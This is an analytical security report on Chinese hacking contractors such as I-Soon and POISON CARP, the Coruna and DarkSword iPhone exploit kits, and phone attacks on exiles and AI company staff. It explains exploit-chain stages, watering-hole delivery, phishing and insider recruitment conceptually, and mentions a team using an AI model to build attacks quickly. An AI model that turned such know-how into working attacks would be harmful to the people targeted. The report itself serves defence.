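*Data From Chinese Security Services Company i-Soon Linked to Previous Chinese APT*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a manual for programs that remotely control iPhones and Android devices, as well as Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Unit 42 could not tell whether I-Soon had developed these tools, resold them or only used them. They are implants, so a customer would still have needed a way to get them onto a phone. The sales manual is also weak evidence that they worked. In a chat from January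 2023, an employee showing the company's products to a colleague asked for patience because there were "some issues" with the Android one.

### The address that ties I-Soon to POISON CARP

In the same chat, the employee sent a server's IP address and a login for a test account. That server had hosted mailnotes.online, a domain that Citizen Lab had listed in its 2019 report on POISON CARP, the group that sent exploit links to Tibetans over WhatsApp. It also hosted the similarly named mailteso.online.

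The dates weaken this link. According to Unit 42, mailteso.online moved to the server in September 2020 and mailnotes.online in August 2021, one and two years after Citizen Lab had exposed the group. By the time of the chat, mailnotes.online had been gone for six months. Domains also change owners, because anyone can register one that has lapsed. If this were the only link, a sceptic could reasonably reject it.

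Older hosting records are much better evidence. In 2019, mailnotes.online shared a different server with gmail.isooncloud.com. The registration record for isooncloud.com lists the name Zheng Huadong, which is also the name of a senior I-Soon executive in the leaked staff list and chats. A subdomain of gmailapp.me, another domain from Citizen Lab's report, was on the same server. Recorded Future found that gmailapp.me and the I-Soon domain had also shared another server in 2018.

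I-Soon probably ran at least some of POISON CARP's servers at about the time Tibetans were receiving the WhatsApp messages. Unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an address by accident, but it is unlikely that the same pair of domains did so on two servers. Somebody could have registered a domain in Zheng's name to frame I-Soon, but few people outside the industry had heard of the company in 2018.

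Despite the shared domains, I-Soon may not have written the exploits. The domains' names suggest email, which fits POISON CARP's fake Gmail apps better than its iPhone exploit chain. That chain matched one that hackers had used on the Uyghur websites, and I-Soon may have received it from a supplier. Recorded Future, like Facebook before it, also treats POISON CARP and Evil Eye as probably separate groups, so the leak is not good evidence that I-Soon was behind the Uyghur watering holes.

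### Three teams, one employer

Recorded Future thinks POISON CARP was one of at least three teams inside I-Soon, along with RedAlpha and RedHotel. RedAlpha specialised in phishing for passwords, and its targets included Tibetans, Uyghurs, think tanks and governments. RedHotel broke into the networks of governments, phone companies and universities. I-Soon had victims in at least 22 countries.

The evidence for RedHotel is particularly good because the dates match. The leaked files refer to data taken from Nepal Telecom in May 2021, the same month that Recorded Future saw what was probably stolen data going from the company to a RedHotel server. For RedAlpha, the links are shared servers in 2018 and a man whose email addresses the group had used to register phishing domains. He had been a partner in a firm that I-Soon's chief executive founded at I-Soon's Chengdu address.

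I-Soon also seems to have attacked a technology company. In 2022 hackers added malware to the installer for a customer-chat program made by Comm100, a Canadian software firm. On 13 June that year an I-Soon employee had written about a server, "This server is ours". Four days later it was distributing malware that tried to contact a subdomain of s3amazonbucket.com. The Comm100 attackers used another subdomain of the same domain. Unit 42 is moderately confident that hackers within I-Soon took part. Recorded Future connects the attack to I-Soon's work for the police against online gambling, so the hackers were probably interested in Comm100's customers rather than its technology.

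This is some of the best evidence for the earlier "hands" claim, that the same people serve both missions. The claim is very likely true of the company. It is less clear for individuals, since the three groups worked so differently that analysts had treated them as separate. The phone team went after Tibetans and the network team institutions. None of the RedHotel break-ins that Recorded Future matched to the leak involved a phone exploit.

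A shared employer makes it easy to pass tools between teams. I-Soon had 122 people in Chengdu, and its network team could have asked its phone team for help, but nothing published from the leak shows that it did. Hackers in China also share tools across employers. More than thirteen groups have used ShadowPad, a Windows program that I-Soon was very likely selling, and several groups use the Android exploit kit MOONSHINE. Knowing who employs POISON CARP helps explain who attacked the Tibetans, but is little help in tracing where the exploits went next.

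The leak apparently did little to slow the company's hackers. On 27 February, less than two weeks later, RedAlpha registered a new domain to imitate an Outlook login page.

### Coruna

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna*, published in March 2026, described an iPhone exploit kit that had passed through at least three parties in one year. The kit contained 23 exploits, which formed five complete chains and covered iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, more than four years of releases.

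| Stage | Exploits | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 5 | Let a web page read and change the browser's memory |
| Pointer authentication bypass | 5 | Get past a chip feature that detects when someone has tampered with the addresses a program uses |
| Sandbox escape | 2 | Break out of the browser's restricted area |
| Kernel | 6 | Take over the core of the system, or leak information needed for that |
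| Page Protection Layer bypass | 5 | Get past a defence that keeps unapproved code from running even after the kernel has fallen |

The hackers behind the 2019 chains could not get past the chip in the iPhone XS and XR. Coruna's developers needed ten of their 23 exploits to defeat two kinds of defence that those earlier chains never had to beat. This gives some idea of how much more work it took to build an iPhone chain by the 2020s.

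Google first found parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used it against a few chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group that Google calls UNC6353 loaded the same code through hidden frames on hacked Ukrainian websites and sent exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year, Google found the whole kit on a very large number of fake Chinese finance and cryptocurrency websites. The criminals behind these sites, UNC6691, operated from China and attacked iPhone users in any location.

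The criminals' implant looked for cryptocurrency wallets and searched the phone's notes for phrases such as "backup phrase". Google learned that the kit was called Coruna because the criminals had carelessly published its debug version on one site, which showed the names its developers used internally.

Every exploit was out of date by then. Apple had fixed the newest browser flaw in January 2024, a year before Google caught the attack by the surveillance company's customer and nearly two years before the criminals' attacks.

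Kaspersky's *Coruna* found that one of the kit's kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used in Operation Triangulation. The Russian security firm discovered that campaign in 2023, when it found that somebody had hacked the iPhones of dozens of its senior employees with invisible iMessages, as SecurityWeek recounts. The other four kernel exploits that Kaspersky analysed share the same underlying code, and the developers wrote two of them after the campaign's discovery. Kaspersky concluded that one team had designed the whole kit rather than assembling it from existing parts.

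The first known victims of any part of Coruna included staff of a technology company, whose phones were attacked with zero-days. Ukrainians and visitors to scam sites were attacked later. Uyghurs and Tibetans don't appear in this sequence, though one would expect to find them near its start if they serve as a proving ground for new exploits.

Coruna's developer is less certain. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes the mobile security firm iVerify, which judged from the code that the tools very likely came from the US government. It also quotes TechCrunch, which cited two anonymous former employees of the American military contractor L3Harris in reporting that the company had built at least part of the kit. Google noted that native English speakers had written the comments in the exploits, which is consistent with a US origin, but it did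 not name a developer. It is also not publicly known how the kit got out. A former L3Harris executive sold exploits to a Russian company, but Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* points out that nobody has shown that this kit left the same way. Google suspects an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits.

iVerify called the attacks the "first known mass iOS attack", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). It is hard to square this with the Uyghur websites of 2019. Coruna may be the first known case in which ordinary criminals did this.

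### DarkSword

Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a second case, a chain for iOS 18.4 to 18.7 that exploits six flaws, three of them as zero-days. To get out of the browser, the attackers first move from the web page's process to the graphics process, which Apple had separated off since the 2019 attacks, and then to a media service that can reach the kernel flaw. The whole chain is written in JavaScript, the language of web pages, so the attackers don't have to make the phone run an unapproved program and can skip the last stage that Coruna needed.

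From November 2025, Google saw several attackers use the exploit kit against people in four countries. They had each adapted the same code, and some did not understand it well. On the hacked Ukrainian sites, UNC6353 had left a comment in Russian saying to set a marker "if uid is still needed". Google took this to mean that the group didn't know whether the later stages required the marker.

Another group, UNC6748, attacked people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site and kept updating the attack throughout November. Its software was supposed to choose between exploits for different iOS versions but, because of a mistake, always fetched the same one. Other users' copies chose correctly, either because those users had fixed the mistake or because the developers had fixed it before passing the code on.

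This is roughly what debugging a new kit on live targets looks like. It happened in Saudi Arabia. There is no sign that the hackers chose these people for practice, and attacks on any group would show them that a loader was broken.

UNC6353's copy was also older in that it lacked support for iOS 18.7, which the other users had been attacking since November. POISON CARP similarly sent Tibetans an old chain and an early implant while better versions existed. In both cases a supplier may have given some customers less capable versions than others, though nobody has published the terms for DarkSword.

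In the spring, DarkSword leaked on GitHub, where attackers with little skill could get it for free, according to a SecurityWeek article copied by the aggregator Fixed Intel. SecurityWeek also reported iVerify's estimate that the chain might affect 296 million iPhone users, about 19 percent of the total. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes that most of the flaws can be exploited on every version of iOS 18.

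### Russian watering holes in 2026

By the autumn, hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service were using DarkSword too. *Poisoned Source* (2026), published in November by the French security firm Sekoia, attributes the attacks with moderate to high confidence to APT29, a group that many analysts associate with that service.

The hackers broke into some websites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer and a major American chemical industry association. They also set up copies of two sites, one for a London hotel near several government buildings and the other for the 250th anniversary of American independence. From 27 August to 3 September, they controlled a script from Plerdy, a Ukrainian web analytics company. Thousands of websites load that script, so the hackers could reach visitors to all of them without breaking into the sites themselves.

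IntelFusions' *Russia's APT29 hijacks websites to hack unpatched phones* (2026) lists the three chains that Sekoia recovered:

- One for iOS 16.7 stole cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to an account.
- DarkSword, used here against iOS 18.5, took messages, passwords, photos and much else.
- An Android chain for Chrome versions 139 to 145, except 143, stole cookies and saved Wi-Fi passwords.

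Apple and Google had fixed every flaw before the campaign started. The hackers' profiling script filled in 394 fields about each device, but almost none affected whether the server sent an exploit. Sekoia could not tell whether the hackers were targeting particular people or collecting from everybody and sorting later, and it did not establish how many phones they had infected (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*).

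Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, described earlier attacks of this kind through Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. The attackers, again probably APT29, used the same exploits as the spyware vendors Intellexa and NSO, also after fixes were available.

### What a bought kit replaces

Put in order, the known users of the two kits look like this.

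| When | Kit | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered in 2023 | An early version of part of Coruna | Unknown | Included dozens of senior Kaspersky employees |
| February 2025 | Coruna | A surveillance company's customer | A few chosen people |
| Summer 2025 | Coruna | UNC6353, suspected Russian spies | Selected visitors to Ukrainian websites |
| Late 2025 | Coruna | UNC6691, criminals operating from China | Anyone who opened the fake finance sites on a vulnerable iPhone |
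| November 2025 | DarkSword | UNC6748 | People in Saudi Arabia |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | DarkSword | Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company | People in Turkey and Malaysia |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | DarkSword | UNC6353 | Visitors to Ukrainian websites |
| Found in October 2026 | DarkSword and two other chains | APT29 | Visitors to Ukrainian, American and other European websites |

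Google did not say whom the customer in Turkey targeted, but the country has a large Uyghur community, so Uyghurs could be among the victims. Apart from this possible case, the communities in this report do not appear in the table.

Resale spreads exploits much further than a shared employer does. Within a year, Coruna reached spies and criminals who, as far as anyone knows, had nothing else in common. No link that strong exists between POISON CARP's iPhone chain and any attack on a company. A hacker who can buy a working kit, or take one from GitHub, doesn't need to develop one on a minority first. UNC6353 could use such a kit without being sure what all the parts did.

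One objection to this is that secondhand kits are old. An AI company's engineer who installed updates promptly would have been safe from Coruna as Google found it in 2025 and from everything Sekoia recovered. DarkSword's first users did have zero-days, but no published version of it attacks iOS 26, which was already Apple's newest system. Breaking into an up-to-date phone still takes new exploits and people who can write them, and perhaps those people do benefit from practice.

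The other objection is that a buyer gets code but not experience. This seems right about dealing with people, since I-Soon's staff knew things that are hard to write down, such as how to keep a Tibetan official talking for hours. It is less convincing about exploits, because a buyer can also learn from a good kit. Coruna's exploits came with extensive notes, and Google warned that several groups now had techniques they could combine with new flaws. APT29's chain for iOS 16.7 may be an early example. It pairs a browser flaw that DarkSword also exploits with a different way to bypass pointer authentication. The hackers could have written their own exploit for that flaw, but they could also have adapted DarkSword's.

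If anything, the exiles are likely to be targeted with these kits long after richer customers have finished with them. A criminal group in China had all of Coruna by the end of 2025, and some of the download links still worked when Google published its findings, so Kaspersky could collect the whole kit. Chinese contractors could have done the same, and could use it cheaply against Uyghurs or Tibetans with old phones. Nobody has reported this, but it would resemble how POISON CARP used published Chrome exploits in 2018 and 2019.

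### Whether AI makes exploits less scarce

This could change if AI models make it much easier to find and exploit flaws in phones, but the attacks described here contain little direct evidence of that. The one specific sign is in the implant that UNC6691 used with Coruna. Google thought a language model might have written some of the implant's log messages, which were in Chinese and contained emoji. Google did not suggest that a model wrote the exploits, and at least two of the flaws they used had already been exploited as zero-days by 2023. If Google is right, AI helped criminals write a wallet stealer that they installed using somebody else's exploits. That is useful to them, but such malware was already easier to obtain than the exploits.

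What AI would do to the supply of exploits depends on defenders as well. On average, the number of working exploits that attackers have in stock is

stock = exploits found per year × average life in years

Faster discovery could make exploits more or less scarce, depending on how long each one lasts before a fix makes it useless. To use invented numbers, if attackers find 12 exploits a year and each lasts 18 months, they have 12 × 1.5 = 18 at any time. If AI doubles the number they find, but Apple and Google use the same tools to discover flaws sooner and the average life falls to six months, the stock drops to 24 × 0.5 = 12.

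AI probably makes things worse for people who don't update. A model that can turn a fix into an exploit in hours would give attackers a steady supply of n-days. It would also increase the danger when a fix is published before users receive it, as happened with the WebKit flaws in the 2019 chains.

Cheaper and shorter-lived exploits would further weaken the case for using exiles as a proving ground. An attacker whose exploit may stop working in a month has little time to test it on exiles before using it on a more important target, but also has less reason to save it. If zero-days became plentiful, contractors on small budgets could afford to use them on exiles again, as hackers did on the Uyghur websites, and updating a phone would protect its owner less than it does now.

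## 2024 to 2026: attacks on technology and AI company staff, and the phone's place in them

In the publicly reported attacks on technology workers that researchers have linked to China, hackers usually sent malware to computers or phished for passwords. The main public evidence of a phone attack on someone at an AI company comes from the security firm iVerify, and Apple rejects iVerify's conclusion.

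### Emails to OpenAI employees

In May 2024, hackers posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem emailed a few OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses, attaching an archive called "some problems.zip". Opening the shortcut file inside would have displayed a list of ChatGPT error messages while installing SugarGh0st RAT, Windows malware that can take screenshots, copy files and run commands. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) attributes the emails to a suspected Chinese group of that name, which had gone after political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

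An outside security team told OpenAI about the emails. OpenAI then contacted the employees and found that its filters had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. It is less clear what happened to those sent to personal accounts, which a company's filters don't normally cover. Many people read personal email on their phones, but this attack would have failed there because it used a Windows shortcut, which does nothing on a phone.

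Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes a campaign with the same attachment. The hackers wrote to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, and noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about US plans to limit China's access to it. The report is unlikely to have prompted the attack, because Proofpoint says it first saw the malicious files that same day.

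The attribution to China is fairly weak. It rests on signs that the malware's operators used Chinese, and Proofpoint offered no further evidence. SugarGh0st is a modified version of gh0st RAT, which GhostNet's operators used when they were spying on Tibetan offices. Gh0st RAT has long been free to download, so this shared code is little evidence of who targeted the AI researchers.

OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the hackers. The users asked about known software flaws and about sending text messages from a program, and requested variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI thought the users had learned nothing they could not have found elsewhere. A year later, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reported that the company had banned accounts that overlapped with two more groups, one tracked by Proofpoint and the other by Volexity. These accounts involved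 hackers using ChatGPT rather than attacking OpenAI's staff.

### Which attacks involved a phone

The table leaves out Operation Aurora, whose known way in was a browser flaw on computers.

| Attack | Target | Method | Was a phone exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comm100, 2022 | A software company, probably to reach its customers | Malware added to an installer | No |
| UNC5221, December 2023 | Users of Ivanti's remote-access equipment | Zero-day in the equipment | No |
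| SweetSpecter, May 2024 | People connected to one AI organisation | Email attachment with Windows malware | No |
| Phishing with GLITTER CARP's infrastructure, November 2024 and March 2025 | Taiwan's chip industry | Phishing emails | No |
| NICKNAME, 2024 to 2025 | Six phones, including at least one linked to an AI company | Possibly a flaw in iMessage | Disputed, as is the Chinese link |

The table partly reflects what security companies can see. Proofpoint filters companies' email, so it notices malicious attachments. Few firms check phones for spyware, and even fewer check phones that employees bought themselves. Citizen Lab's early work with Tibetan groups had the same bias.

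Phone attacks on technology staff certainly happen, as Kaspersky's employees found in Operation Triangulation, but nothing published ties that case to China.

### The NICKNAME crashes

iVerify collects crash logs from its customers' phones to look for signs of spyware. In late 2024 it noticed a strange crash in imagent, the background program that handles iMessage traffic. The phones belonged to people connected with political campaigns, media organisations, governments and AI companies in the United States and the European Union, according to iVerify (2025).

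The crashes involved a minor iMessage feature. People can choose a name and photo for their contacts to see, and when they change either one, iMessage sends the contacts a "Nickname Update". iVerify's *What's in a (Nick)name* describes a flaw in how iMessage handled these updates. The program kept a list of them in memory, and one thread could be reading the list, to pass it to other parts of the system, while another thread was adding a new update. If the timing was wrong, the first thread would follow an address to memory that the program had already released. This is a use-after-free, the same type of flaw as in chain 4's sandbox escape.

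An attacker might trigger the flaw by sending many updates in quick succession. The phone doesn't have to display anything when an update arrives, so this would be a zero-click attack. The attacker would still need to know where things were in the phone's memory, which would probably require a second flaw, and would need more exploits to take over the phone. Apple fixed the problem in iOS 18.3 by having the program pass on an unchangeable copy of the list.

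iVerify looked at crash data from nearly 50,000 phones between April 2024 and January 2025. Its figures for how rare the crash was don't agree. A table in the technical report gives 0.0016 percent of all crash-related logs, the text next to it says less than 0.001 percent, and the blog post says 0.0001 percent. The discrepancy probably matters little, because many harmless bugs are just as rare. The more interesting evidence is whose phones crashed.

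Suppose a share *h* of the phones in the sample belong to people a foreign government might want to hack. If the bug strikes phones at random, the probability that all *k* affected phones belong to such people is

probability = *h*^*k*

iVerify found the crash on four phones. If 5 percent of its users are likely targets, the probability is 0.05^4, or one in 160,000. If half of them are, it is one in 16. iVerify says that the overwhelming majority of its users are ordinary people and employees, but gives no number. Its idea of a likely target is also broad, and it is easy to find a reason why somebody might be a target after the phone has crashed.

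The bug may also be more likely to affect campaign workers and journalists. Someone who messages hundreds of people will receive more Nickname Updates than most iPhone owners, so two are more likely to arrive at once. That could explain some of the pattern without hacking.

### Two phones with other signs

Additional evidence came from two phones. One belonged to a senior government official in the EU, who received a threat notification from Apple about thirty days after the crash. Apple sends these to people it believes spyware operators have individually targeted. The official was therefore probably a target, but the notification doesn't connect the attack to the crash.

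iVerify examined another phone in detail. About 20 seconds after the crash, something had changed a series of folders for message attachments, and the folders were empty. Spyware operators have deleted attachments in this way to remove traces of an attack. The owner could also have been deleting messages in bulk, though iVerify points out that it happened well outside business hours.

Similar changes appeared on the phone about 80 days later. The report's conclusion says that the deletions came exactly 20 seconds after a crash "on two occasions", but its timeline lists only one imagent crash log, at the beginning. The later deletions are therefore weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests.

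iVerify did not recover an implant or any other part of an exploit chain. It had moderate confidence that somebody had tried to exploit the phones and that at least one attempt had succeeded. The blog post is less careful, and refers to two phones with "clear signs of successful exploitation".

### The AI company and the Chinese link

No one has named the AI company or described the phone owner's job. The blog post refers to AI companies in the plural, while Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025) mentions only one. The owner could have been a researcher with access to unreleased models, or an executive whose political contacts interested the hackers more than the company's technology did.

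iVerify's case for Chinese involvement is that all the victims fell into at least one of three categories. Chinese hackers had already targeted them, for example in the Salt Typhoon attacks on phone companies, or their business conflicted with the Chinese Communist Party's interests or was of particular interest to it, or they had been active against the party. iVerify said the evidence was circumstantial and not enough for a clear attribution. The business category could include almost anyone senior at an American AI company.

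If iVerify is right that the attacks happened and that China was behind them, the same hackers used one iPhone flaw against activists and technology workers within a few months of each other. This would be much better evidence that the same hackers target both groups than anything else known from phone attacks. It would not show that activists were targeted first, because iVerify has not published the date of each crash or each victim's category.

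### Apple's denial, and what could settle the matter

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said Apple had analysed iVerify's information and strongly disagreed. He said Apple's own data from iPhones pointed to a "conventional software bug", and that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence of an attack.

Apple is better placed than anyone to know, since it sees crashes from far more than 50,000 phones, but it did not publish the data. It had published none in its 2019 dispute with Google either. Apple has an obvious interest in the answer, and so does iVerify, which sells protection against such attacks.

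Apple could fairly easily supply some of the missing evidence by saying how often the same crash occurred on ordinary people's phones. If it was about as common there, iVerify's case would mostly fail. Apple's explanation would be hard to believe if the crash hardly ever occurred except on phones whose owners also received threat notifications.

Researchers could also try to cause the crash on an old version of iOS. iVerify followed a Nickname Update through Apple's code on a Mac and reached the point where the phones had crashed, but did not report triggering the crash. It had not finished fuzzing, and thought the results would probably raise its confidence. It is still unclear whether normal messaging can ever cause the crash or only a rapid burst of updates can, and whether a stranger can send the updates. iVerify found that a device processes updates from unknown senders, but in its tests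 an update got through only if the two parties had already been in contact.

The best confirmation would be an implant, or the malicious messages, recovered from a phone examined soon after it crashed. iVerify examined the phones too late for that. The flaw is certain, and an attack on at least one of these people is plausible, but no one has proven that hackers exploited the phone of someone at an AI company.

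### What an employee's phone would give an attacker

An implant with full privileges can copy whatever the employee can read on the phone, including work chats and email. Even strong encryption in a messaging app doesn't prevent this, as Beer's test of the 2019 implant showed. LightSpy can also record the screen, according to InternetUA's *Китайське шпигунське ПЗ атакує жертв у 13 країнах* (2026), so its operators can read apps they have no special module for.

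The phone can also help the attacker log in elsewhere. Many companies ask employees to confirm each login with a code or a tap on their phone, assuming that a thief who has the password won't have the phone. An attacker who controls the phone may have both, since the keychain holds saved passwords. Stolen cookies can let the attacker in without a password. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that Sekoia thought the Russian hackers it caught this autumn might have used cookies from phones to get into webmail.

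A hacked phone's microphone can also record meetings that nobody put in writing, and its location shows who visits which data centre or who is interviewing at a rival company. Private photos, or evidence of debts or an affair, could help an intelligence service pressure the employee.

An attacker is much less likely to get the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a phone. Companies keep them on servers that a personal phone normally has no reason to reach. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, more than most phones can hold. Uploading that much over a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take more than nine days. Many companies also accept logins to important systems only from laptops they manage, so a stolen code or cookie isn't enough to get into those systems.

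The files an attacker wants may not be large, however, because an engineer can describe a useful training method in a few chat messages. The attacker could also learn from the engineer's phone which colleagues have access to the weights and how they write to each other, which would help in impersonating one of them.

### Cheaper ways to reach staff

An intelligence service can also pay people. On 3 June 2026, the Five Eyes security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a warning about recruitment through job sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* called it the partnership's first joint bulletin of its kind and mentioned thousands of adverts.

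According to the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, officers of China's military intelligence services, or people working with them, pose as recruiters for consultancies outside China and rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. An applicant writes a trial report on a harmless subject such as trade. The recruiter then says the client needs something less public and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Each report earns the applicant between a few hundred and several thousand dollars.

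The bulletin is mainly about people in defence, foreign policy and the military. It also covers anyone with "privileged" information, which would include many AI company employees, though it doesn't mention them specifically. China has repeatedly called such accusations "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

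This approach is cheap enough to try on large numbers of people. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said that Chinese-linked actors had approached about 20,000 people in the UK through LinkedIn and similar sites, according to Al Majalla's *China's increasingly effective spy tactics raise alarm in the West*. Even at several thousand dollars a report, a recruiter could buy hundreds of reports for the price of one good iPhone exploit chain. An employee who agrees to help can also explain what a document means and answer follow-up questions.

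Spies who try to recruit a target risk being reported with every approach. An exploit needs no cooperation, and the victim may never find out. Spies can also combine the two methods. Once a fake recruiter has moved the conversation to a messaging app, the applicant is probably reading it on a personal phone and expecting links and documents. POISON CARP spent hours trying to create that situation with its Tibetan targets.

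### Employees who belong to the targeted communities

Some technology workers are Uyghurs, Tibetans or Hong Kongers. A Uyghur engineer at a chip company might interest the Chinese police because of relatives in Kashgar, and Chinese industry because of their work. Hackers collecting information for either would want access to the engineer's phone.

The engineer could install an infected Uyghur keyboard app that hackers made for the whole community, then use it to type a work password. Nobody would have to transfer a tool from one mission to the other. If the hackers work for a contractor, it might notice the employer's name in the stolen data and look for a buyer. HarfangLab thought that companies like I-Soon sometimes stole data before they had a customer for it. Nobody has published a case like this involving a technology company, but such an attack would not require a new exploit or a special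 plan.

Anyone recruiting insiders could also use the pressure on families that Szadziewski described. According to the Canadian page, foreign intelligence services try to recruit the friends and relatives of people in sensitive jobs. An employee whose brother is in a camp has more to lose by refusing than one who receives an offer on LinkedIn.

An employer that distrusted these employees would probably make things worse, because it would give them good reason to keep quiet about a threat. It would do better to offer them a separate work phone and a person to call, and to make clear that they won't lose their jobs for reporting a threat. Many of them have more experience with this kind of attack than their company's security team does.

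### Defences and the stage each one interrupts

| Defence | What it interrupts | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates | Exploits for flaws that the maker has fixed | Zero-days, and fixes that reach some phones late |
| Lockdown Mode on iPhones | Delivery of the attack, and many browser exploits | Files the user accepts, and phishing |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement on newer iPhones | Exploits that corrupt memory | Other kinds of flaw, and programs that run without it |
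| Advanced Protection on Android | Fake apps from outside the official store, and some browser exploits | Malicious apps in the official store, and phishing |
| Hardware login keys | The use of a phished password | Access granted to a malicious app, and logins stolen from an infected phone |
| Keeping work off personal phones | The step from the phone to the employer | Recordings, location and pressure on the owner |

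Updates would have stopped most of the exploit-based attacks in this report. They also matter for people who never open suspicious links. In October 2026 iVerify and a partner disclosed DeadTag, a campaign in which attackers took over abandoned advertising and analytics domains that at least 6,600 legitimate websites still referred to, and used them to send exploits to iPhones, according to Bastille's *iVerify Security Research iPhone Hacks* (2025). An engineer could have visited one of those sites during ordinary browsing.

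Owners of older phones sometimes have to wait longer for security fixes. In late September 2026 Apple fixed a zero-day in the part of its software that draws images, which attackers had used in what Apple called an extremely sophisticated attack (Kovacs, 2026, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*). Meta's security team found the flaw, but that doesn't mean Meta's staff were the targets, since Meta also runs WhatsApp. Phones on iOS 18, such as the iPhone XS, got the fix about four weeks later (Kovacs, 2026, *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*), and until then their owners could not patch a flaw that was already public (an n-day).

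A similar doubt applies to Sekoia's chain for iOS 16.7. Sekoia said every flaw had a fix before the attacks began, but *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* found no mention of one of the chain's two flaws in three of Apple's security notices for that version. Fixing the other flaw may have been enough to stop the chain.

A hardware login key would have stopped GLITTER CARP from using a stolen Google password. The key, a small device, signs each login for one web address, so a copied login page at another address gets nothing useful. The key doesn't stop OAuth attacks like SEQUIN CARP's. An employer can prevent those by blocking apps it hasn't approved, but only on work accounts.

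Most of the infected Uyghur and Tibetan apps spread outside the official store, and Android's Advanced Protection blocks apps from such sources. This restriction is a minor inconvenience for a software engineer but a bigger problem for someone whose language the official apps don't support. The setting also turns off a Chrome feature that speeds up web pages and that exploits often abuse, but it would not necessarily protect the outdated browser engines inside chat apps, which MOONSHINE attacks.

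### Lockdown Mode and Calif's demonstration

Apple designed Lockdown Mode for the few people who might face highly sophisticated attacks. Adorno (2026) explains in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* that it blocks most message attachments, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from anyone the user hasn't called in the past 30 days. The mode also turns off the compiler in Safari that several of the 2019 exploits attacked. MacRumors reported that Coruna's code stops if it detects that the mode is on.

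According to Dark Reading's *Apple 'Lockdown Mode' Attack Subverts Key iPhone Security Feature*, Apple has enforced parts of Lockdown Mode in the kernel since iOS 17, which makes it harder for an attacker already on the phone to undo it without a restart. iVerify's Rocky Cole told Axios that Lockdown Mode likely could have helped against NICKNAME, but iVerify wrote in its technical report that it could not verify any effect.

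In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful attack by commercial spyware on a device in Lockdown Mode. On 3 November a security team called Calif posted a video of itself hacking an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on.

Calif had shown related attacks a few weeks earlier at the Hexacon conference in Paris. *iPhone* (Calif, 2026) lists a one-click attack through Signal among them. According to *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*, the team infected phones running iOS 27.0.1 by sending a PDF, and the infection survived a restart, which no public jailbreak had done since iOS 9. The 2019 implant would not have survived a restart.

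In the November video, the phone's owner accepts a malicious PDF through AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files between nearby devices. The phone is hacked moments later. The owner then installs iOS 27.2, and the hack survives the update. According to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, team member Stefan Esser told the German news site Heise that in Lockdown Mode, a PDF that arrives through AirDrop or Safari opens in Apple's Preview app, which then runs with Memory Integrity Enforcement. Esser said the team had found a way around that as well.

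This protection is relevant to many of the exploits described so far. The chip labels each piece of memory and each address that refers to it. When the phone reuses a piece of memory, the label changes, so an old address no longer matches and the phone stops the program. That should catch most use-after-free exploits, including any for NICKNAME. iVerify has also pointed out that defences built into the chip are harder to bypass than those in software. Calif's result, if it is what Esser says, shows that a skilled team can still bypass them.

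Some people doubted the video. One Apple news site noted that AI has made such videos easy to fake, and that Calif could have hacked the phone before recording began. Adorno called the video the first confirmation that attackers can get past Lockdown Mode, and Esser's explanation adds useful detail, but neither is independent of Calif. The claim is still probably true, given what the team showed in Paris and its plan to report the flaws to Apple. On 12 November, Rechsteiner reported that Apple had not fixed the flaw that lets the hack survive an update, because Calif had not yet sent it the details.

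The demonstration does not contradict Apple's statement in March, which was about spyware attacks on real victims. The attack requires the victim to accept the file, and by default AirDrop takes files only from contacts. But if Esser is right that Preview handles PDFs from Safari in the same way, an attacker may be able to send a link instead of standing nearby. It is unknown whether the attack can infect a phone that already runs iOS 27.2.

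Esser described Apple's claims about Lockdown Mode as mostly marketing, and said the mode could turn features off, strengthen some protections, or reduce a zero-click attack to a one-click attack. Reducing an attack to one-click is still useful, because a Tibetan official or an engineer who has to be persuaded to open a file may become suspicious, and the hackers risk the target forwarding the conversation to a researcher.

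Calif's methods may matter more than this one exploit. Rechsteiner cites a talk in which the team said it has access to an unreleased OpenAI model for security work and can use it to build zero-click and one-click attacks within hours. The developers of the 2019 chains worked for more than two years to keep up with Apple. If Chinese contractors get a comparable model, they will have little need to practise on people's phones, and zero-days could become easy enough to build that they would use them against both exiles and engineers.
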